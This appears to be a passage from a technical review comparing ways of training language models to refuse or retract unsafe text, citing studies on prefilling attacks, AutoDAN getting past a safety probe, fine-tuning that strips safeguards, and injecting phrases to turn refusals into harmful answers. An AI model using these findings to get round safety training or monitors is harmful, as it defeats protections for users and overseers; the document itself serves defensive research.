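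One of their side experiments is relevant to BSAFE+, which has each model write its own safe answers. Training Gemma 2 2B on its own refusals and answers gave an attack success rate 46.8% lower, in relative terms, than training it on text from other sources. The model also answered more harmless requests. This is separate evidence for using a model's own answers, although it comes from one small model and a different kind of training.

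### Resisting prefilling without harmful openings

The fail-closed training data contain no harmful openings, so the method helps test whether a model needs them to resist prefilling. Coalson and Hong started each of their five models' answers with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable reply. Averaged over models and lengths, the attack succeeded 49.6% of the time before training and 21.7% after.

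Failure rates after training varied widely between models. Llama 3 8B still failed in 83.5% to 87.5% of cases, while the two Gemma models and Qwen never failed in more than 5.5%. Without Llama 3, the average after training was about 6%. Some models, but not all, can therefore learn to resist a short harmful opening without training on one. Coalson and Hong suggest that some models may need training aimed at prefilling. They didn't include recovery training in this test, so it can't show which method works better. Their longest opening was also only a twentieth as long as those in the 500-token test.

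*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* does make a direct comparison. This is the paper that blames shallow safety on token position. Its remedy starts from "base-favoured" tokens, those to which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. In an early experiment, the researchers lowered the score of each such token v while Llama 3.1 8B was writing:

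new score(v) = aligned score(v) − α · [base score(v) − aligned score(v)].

This amplifies whatever difference safety training has made. It cut the success rate of four-token prefilling from 47.5% to 0.2%. The aligned model evidently still favoured safe answers after the harmful opening, but too weakly to change the answer by itself. This agrees well with the results of the header probe, which used a quite different method.

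The method takes a lot of computation because two models have to run side by side, so the researchers built a similar penalty into training. On Llama 2 7B, prefilling succeeded in 23.0% of cases before training, 0.8% after recovery training and 0.5% after training with the penalty. If this test used the same 384 requests as another experiment in the paper, the last two figures represent about three and two successful attacks. The results for suffix attacks were similar, at 1.6% and 0.4%. The more elaborate method therefore has no clear advantage over ordinary recovery examples on the one model where the researchers tested both.

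With the new method, prefilling attacks still succeeded more often on newer models than on Llama 2. Their success rate fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3 8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen2.5 7B. Much of this research uses Llama 2, which may make any of these methods look better than they would on a current model.

The evidence for the paper's explanation is weaker than the evidence for its remedy. The paper treats base-favoured tokens as a sign that safety training is incomplete, yet harmful contexts had about 45 of them near the start of the answer and 35 later on. They were most common where training had changed the model most. Any two different probability distributions must each favour some tokens more than the other does, since a token can only gain probability that others lose. Most of the base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting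 and common words.

### Safety that later training removes

A model that resists long harmful openings may lose this ability when a customer fine-tunes it. Zhang and colleagues trained the recovery-trained Gemma model on the harmless instructions in Alpaca. After 50 steps, its refusal rate with a 100-token harmful opening had fallen from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made safety more durable under harmless fine-tuning, but the ability to switch to refusing partway through an answer seems much less durable than the ability to refuse at the start.

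The header probe still caught more than 99% of 100-token harmful openings after 1,000 steps of the same training. It did less well against attacks through the prompt. After 500 steps, AutoDAN got past it on Gemma 38% to 50% of the time, up from 2% before the fine-tuning, depending on whether the probe read the model with or without the fine-tuned weights. The signal remains in some form, but a provider should probably retrain and retest the probe whenever it changes the model.

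*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* instead tries to protect the model during fine-tuning by keeping its probabilities for 50 safety tokens steady. To choose them, the researchers had an aligned Qwen2.5 7B model answer harmful requests. They then calculated how much more probable each token was under the aligned model than under the base model, averaged over every position in the answers. The top ten tokens include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

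Raising the scores of these 50 tokens in the base model reduced attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%. Forbidding them raised attack success only to 41.5%, so the model could still often refuse using different words. Doing either to 50 random tokens made almost no difference.

The method needs a frozen copy of the aligned model as a reference for what the probabilities should be. If the customer's data contain a harmful answer, the copy has to read the start of that answer, which may make it less likely to refuse and therefore a worse reference. This is another effect of shallow alignment. To counter it, the researchers also have the copy read the answer after only the header, without the request, and they mix the two predictions.

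This step mattered more than any other. When 10% of the training examples for a news classification task were harmful, adding the step reduced attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 51.5% to 10.5%. Attack success was 13.5% with the complete method, which relaxes the correction later in the answer, compared with 95.0% for ordinary fine-tuning and 45.5% for Qi and colleagues' constraint on the first five tokens.

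The paper has no prefilling test, so it doesn't show whether the method would preserve late refusals. Its token list would also suit a BSAFE+ model poorly, because the backtrack command would be unlikely to reach the top 50. The list comes from answers that are safe from the start, where there is nothing to backtrack from. A developer would have to add the command by hand or compute the list on answers that contain violations. The controlled fine-tuning that Sel and colleagues designed for BSAFE avoids this problem by protecting the backtrack tokens directly.

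## Injected violations compared with written refusals

A BSAFE+ model needs a special command, a program that carries the command out, and some protection for the command during later fine-tuning. Refusal data need none of this, so the extra work is justified only if injected violations have some advantage over refusals. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same prompts, one with refusals and the other with injected violations. None of the studies discussed here does that, so the evidence comes from experiments that each cover part of the comparison.

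| | Refusals written by people | Refusals written by models | Injected violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an example | A person's time | A model's answer | A model's answer and a model's violation |
| What the label covers | The whole request | The whole request | One passage, with its start and end |
| Who judges the harm | A person | A model | The model that writes the violation |
| Harms covered | Requests that people collect | Requests that people or models supply | Whatever the writing model will produce |
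| Typical false alarm | Refusing a harmless question | Refusing a harmless question | Retracting a harmless sentence |
| Extra software in use | None | None | An output handler |

### How far a few refusals go

Refusals take little work to produce, mainly because a model needs so few of them. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) credits a 2023 paper, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, with showing that a small amount of safety data can make a model much less harmful. The training set in *Think Before Refusal* had 2,000 examples, including 200 harmful requests chosen to cover many kinds of harm. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) mixed 1,000 harmful prompts, with safe answers by GPT-4o, into 20,000 ordinary examples.

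People can write or check every answer in a set of 200 refusals. If each one takes five minutes, the set takes about 17 hours. At the same speed, the 300,000 examples in the BSAFE+ set would take 25,000 hours.

BSAFE+ training involves a harder task, though, because the model has to learn a new command and count tokens, while refusals only teach a model to choose between two kinds of answer it can already write. The 300,000 examples may also be far more than necessary, since Qi and colleagues taught late refusals with 256.

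*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding safety examples during fine-tuning doesn't always make a model safer, and that too many made it reject harmless questions. The paper also describes good safety data as expensive and often dependent on manual curation. Lyu and colleagues had already found that adding more refusals of the usual kind did little against prefilling.

### Who decides what counts as harmful

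People who write refusals also judge the requests, and their judgement is useful on borderline ones. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected human labels for prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified. Replacing the original labels with the new ones raised a safety classifier's F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that are flagged with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.) Adding people's descriptions of what the user seemed to want raised the score to 0.822.

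These are small gains, and the people often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and here it was 0.55. If each annotator called half of the prompts harmful, two of them would agree on about 78%, compared with 50% by chance. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. It's hard to say how much higher, because most papers don't report it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement figures in most of their methodology sections.

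How well models imitate human judgement depends on how they are asked. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), Llama 3.1 405B agreed with people about which of two answers was less harmful in 81.6% of cases when it scored each answer separately, but in only 60.3% when it chose between them directly.

An injected violation has a more precise label than a written refusal in one respect, because the program records exactly where the passage begins and ends. But the program can't confirm that the passage is harmful. That depends on the model that wrote it, and BSAFE+ violations are often mild enough for people to disagree about them. Having people check all 300,000 at ten seconds each would take about 830 hours. Checking a random sample of 3,000 would take about eight hours and show how often the model had inserted something harmless.

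### Human-written and model-written data

No study seems to have compared refusals by people with refusals by models on the same requests. The two closest experiments each differ from that comparison in an important way.

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) removed the safety training from four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They then trained one copy of each model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of about 70,000 human-annotated preference examples, and another copy on automatically generated data. To generate this data, a program looked for prompts on which the model currently failed, sampled several answers from the model, and had two other models rate the answers for safety and helpfulness.

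The automatic sets were 6 to 11 times smaller than the human-annotated one, but the models trained on them were 17.1% safer on a group of harmful prompts and 12.3% safer on SALAD-Bench, a much larger test. They were 6.75% less helpful on the first test and 7.5% more helpful on the second. Human raters also gave them slightly better scores for safety and helpfulness.

Gemma 2 2B accounts for much of the difference on the first test. Its automatic version was 36.3% safer and 27.2% less helpful than the version trained on human annotations. If the averages count the four models equally, the other three were on average about 11% safer and lost almost no helpfulness.

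The experiment shows that a developer can make a small model safer without human annotation, at least when the data target that model's own failures. It provides less evidence about large models, or about models that have kept their original safety training. It also isn't a clean test of whether people or models should write safety data, because the automatic prompts targeted each model's current weaknesses while the human-annotated set stayed fixed, and that set also contained answers written by models.

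Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, kept the prompts fixed but used ordinary questions. They started with Dolly, a set of about 15,000 questions with human-written answers, and had models of several sizes answer the same questions. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the different sets of answers.

Training on either kind of data could weaken the models' safeguards, even though the data weren't meant to be harmful. After training on human answers, the models' harmful responses were often poorly written. Training on model-written answers preserved response quality, which makes harmful responses more useful for misuse. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because another Llama model graded both harm and quality.

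The same study measured the perplexity of the different texts under the models before training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is higher for text the models predict less well.

| Who wrote the answer | Median perplexity for Llama 3.1 8B | Average loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1.32 | 0.28 |
| Other models of similar size | 2.60 | 0.96 |
| People | 7.04 | 1.95 |

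A typical human-written token thus adds about seven times as much to the loss as one the model wrote itself, and much of that must come from wording and style. This supports the BSAFE+ practice of having each model write its own safe answers. *More is Less* (2025) reports a similar result for preference training on safety data. In tests on six models, combining answers from several models worked well for general tasks but poorly for safety, and the models learned safety better from their own outputs.

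A few hundred human refusals probably do little harm to a model's style, because they make up a small part of the training data. With hundreds of thousands of examples, who wrote the text matters much more.

### Refusals that keep the useful part

The varied model-written answers in *Aegis2.0* (2025) show that a refusal can say more than "no". OpenAI's safe completions also change what training rewards.

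In the first stage, a reasoning model reads the safety policy for the request's category and writes an answer. It can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest something else. A second model removes unsafe answers, and the remaining ones become training examples without the policy text. The reinforcement learning stage then rewards each answer with

r = h · s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1.

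Suppose a flat refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, a refusal with good alternatives has h = 0.6 and s = 1, and a complete answer with a minor violation has h = 1 and s = 0.5. The rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, so the model earns the most by refusing and offering good alternatives. If the refusal with alternatives had h = 0.4 instead, the minor violation would earn more. The formula gives serious violations no reward, but it can still favor minor ones over refusals.

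*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares safe-completion training with refusal training, using two models with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and otherwise the same data. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear, slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and about equally safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

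Some of that last gain follows from the scale, which gives a flat refusal the lowest score. The human evaluation is better evidence. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%, and considered a third fewer of its answers clearly unsafe.

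A model trained on safe completions can keep the useful part of an answer without first writing a violation and deleting it. This weakens one of the main arguments for injected violations, that refusal training discards useful text. But the tests used only prompts, so they don't show what the model does when its answer already contains a violation.

Two other projects preserve useful content in different ways. *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts a model's internal activations while it writes, so that it still refuses but adds explanations and alternatives. *WALKSAFE*, by Pan, Tian and colleagues, edits the request to avoid both the cost of annotated refusals and the loss of useful content in flat refusals. For example, a request for a leadership guide that explains why women make bad managers might become a request for a leadership guide, which the model can answer.

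A program finds what to remove by breaking the request into pairs of things and the relations between them. A classifier gives each relation a risk score ρ, and random walks then cross each relation with probability 1 − ρ. The program removes the relation with the highest product of risk and crossing frequency, and repeats this until the remaining risk is low enough. This rule is odd because, if the frequency equaled the crossing probability, the product would be ρ(1 − ρ), which is 0.25 for a risk of 0.5 but only 0.09 for a risk of 0.9. The program would then remove the moderate-risk relation first. Pan and colleagues nevertheless report better results than all their baselines on three models.

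Editing the request works when the harm is in the request. It can't fix a sexist sentence in the answer to a harmless question about leadership, because the question contains nothing to remove.

### What injected examples add and leave out

The strongest argument for injected violations is that they show the model a violating sentence inside an otherwise safe answer, which refusal data don't, however well written they are. Injected examples give the model practice at keeping the rest of the answer, and the developer doesn't have to pay anyone to label them.

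The data, though, contains only the harms that the writing model produces when asked for a subtle violation. A safety-trained model may refuse to write them. *Direct Advantage Regression* reports no harmlessness results for Llama 3 because the model's safety training made too many of its judgements invalid. Llama 3 only had to compare harmful texts, and safety training is likely to interfere more with writing them. A developer can use a model that refuses less, but that model has its own bias towards certain kinds of harm.

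Refusal data can draw on a wider range of harms. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turns potentially harmful web text into conversations in which a user makes an inappropriate request and the assistant refuses and explains why. The harms come from what people have published, including some that a model might not generate on its own or might refuse to. The same texts could be used to write injected violations, although fitting the harmful content into an unrelated answer would be harder.

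Injection also creates a sudden drop in probability where the text switches from one writer to another, and a model may learn to react to that drop instead of to the harm. Schaffelder and Gatt measured a perplexity of 1.32 for a model's own text and 2.60 for text by another model. A run of 20 tokens has a probability of about 0.004 at the first perplexity and about 0.000000005 at the second. The real difference may be smaller, because these figures are for complete answers and an injected passage has to fit its surroundings. Having the trained model write the violations too would reduce the drop, if the model didn't refuse.

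### Reading unsafe text without learning to write it

Every injected example contains text that the model should never write, and masking is meant to make it safe to train on. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well masking works in a method called SLUNG.

They took a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B, a small model whose developers had rigorously filtered toxic text out of its training data. They then ran the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining with about 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit discussions mixed in. A classifier rated every Reddit sentence, since even a toxic discussion contains harmless ones. For the risky sentences, the researchers compared three kinds of loss:

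- the ordinary loss, −log p, which makes each token more probable
- no loss, which is masking
- the unlikelihood loss, −log(1 − p), which makes each token less probable

The model trained with the ordinary loss generated significantly more toxic text than any other version. Masking greatly reduced the amount of toxic text, and the model's internal states distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones better than after ordinary training. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve this ability, so the improvement apparently required toxic text in the training data.

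The model can still learn from masked text because it processes that text to predict later words. For example, training it to predict a harmless sentence after a toxic one also adjusts how it processes the toxic one. In an injected example, the model next predicts the retraction, which should make the lesson more direct than it is with Reddit text.

Masking didn't remove the risk completely. In shorter runs that varied the amount of toxic text, adding more made the masked model slightly more toxic, though much less than it did the model trained with the ordinary loss. Perhaps the classifier missed some toxic sentences, which the model then learned to write. This should be less of a problem with injected data, since the program doesn't need a classifier to find the passage it inserted.

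A second experiment used fine-tuning, as safety recipes do, but with names instead of toxic text. The aim was to teach the model facts about invented authors without teaching it to write their names.

| Loss on the names | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

Masking almost stopped the model from writing names, although nothing penalized it for doing so. Masking also reduced accuracy somewhat. Before any of this training, 57.5% of the model's answers contained a name, mostly because it copied names from the questions.

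The unlikelihood loss suppressed names best, but in the Reddit experiment it made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1 for masking. This is a good reason to prefer masking for injected violations, which can consist entirely of ordinary words that a developer wouldn't want the model to avoid, as in "He is smart and confident."

These results come from one small model, and Wang and colleagues didn't test whether jailbreaks could elicit content from its training data. The results support masking injected passages, and they suggest that BSAFE takes an unnecessary risk by training on a second copy of each harmful passage.

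A set of injected violations is also more dangerous to publish than a set of refusals, because anyone can train on it without the mask. Saha and colleagues easily removed their models' safety training by fine-tuning on 15,582 harmful questions and answers from a public dataset, and general ability changed by less than 1% on average. Subtle violations inside good answers would probably do less damage per example. Publishing the weights of a BSAFE+ model creates a milder form of this risk, since anyone who runs the model privately can read the text it retracts.

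### Making preference pairs from broken refusals

Developers can also use injection to improve refusals. *From Threat to Tool* (2025) describes a method that starts with a harmful request and the model's refusal, then injects phrases to get a second answer that complies. The refusal becomes the preferred answer in a preference pair and the harmful answer becomes the rejected one, so nobody has to write or label either.

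The training method is SimPO, which resembles DPO but needs no reference model. Its loss is

L = −log σ( (β/T) · log p(y⁺ | x) − (β/T′) · log p(y⁻ | x) − γ ),

where T and T′ are the lengths of the two answers and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win.

Dividing the log-probability by length matters because refusals are short. If a refusal has 20 tokens with an average probability of 0.5, and a harmful answer has 300 tokens with an average of 0.7, the logarithms of their total probabilities are about −14 and −107, so the refusal already appears far more likely. Per token, the values are −0.69 and −0.36, so the harmful answer scores higher and training still has a preference to correct.

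As with BSAFE+, the labels come from how the program made the data, so they are correct only if the first answer was a refusal and the second was harmful. But the pairs teach something different, because they compare two complete answers to a harmful request, and neither answer returns from unsafe text to safe text. The method uses injection to produce refusal data with little effort, but it does not address the stereotype in the leadership answer.

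### False refusals and false retractions

Established tests measure the main side effect of refusal training, which is that models refuse harmless prompts. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a measured refusal rate of 10% is accurate to about 4 percentage points. OR-Bench-Hard-1K is larger and has harder prompts, chosen because language models often reject them, so refusal rates on the two tests can't be compared directly.

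Training data for reducing over-refusal are also easy to make. *FalseReject* (2025) adds 1,300 examples to 12,000 ordinary ones. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), one model writes requests that sound risky but are harmless, a second judges them and a third answers. The instructions require real ambiguity, such as a good intention combined with a doubtful method.

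All of these tests and examples are about whether a model answers a request. A BSAFE+ model could answer every XSTest question and still delete harmless sentences as it writes, and the refusal rate wouldn't show it.

The same remedy could work for retractions. A model would inject a sentence that sounds like a violation but is acceptable in context, such as "He is smart and confident" in a biography of a particular man, and the training target would continue without a retraction. Mixed with the violations, these examples would teach the trained model to consider context, and they would take no more work to make. The published BSAFE+ recipe doesn't include them.

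### The nearest comparisons

Zhang and colleagues' RESET experiments and Peng and colleagues' experiments with flawed reasoning come closest to the missing comparison between injected violations and written refusals. Neither group injected violations into safe answers, but both trained models on the same prompts with and without practice at recovery. The safest models in both sets of experiments had that practice, which is a reason to add it to refusal training but not a reason to stop using refusals.

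Injected violations and written refusals are hard to compare directly because they mostly need different prompts. Refusals respond to harmful requests, while most BSAFE+ violations interrupt answers to harmless ones. Safe completions offer a way around this problem, because a partial answer to a sensitive question is worth keeping and typically goes wrong by including a sentence with too much detail.

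A developer could train one copy of a model on such answers unchanged, and a second copy on the same answers with a violating sentence injected, masked and retracted in some of them. Both copies would train on the same requests and safe text, so any difference between them would come from the injected violations and the command that removes them. The developer would need to test both prefilled answers and answers that the model writes from the start, and count the harmless sentences that the second copy deletes.
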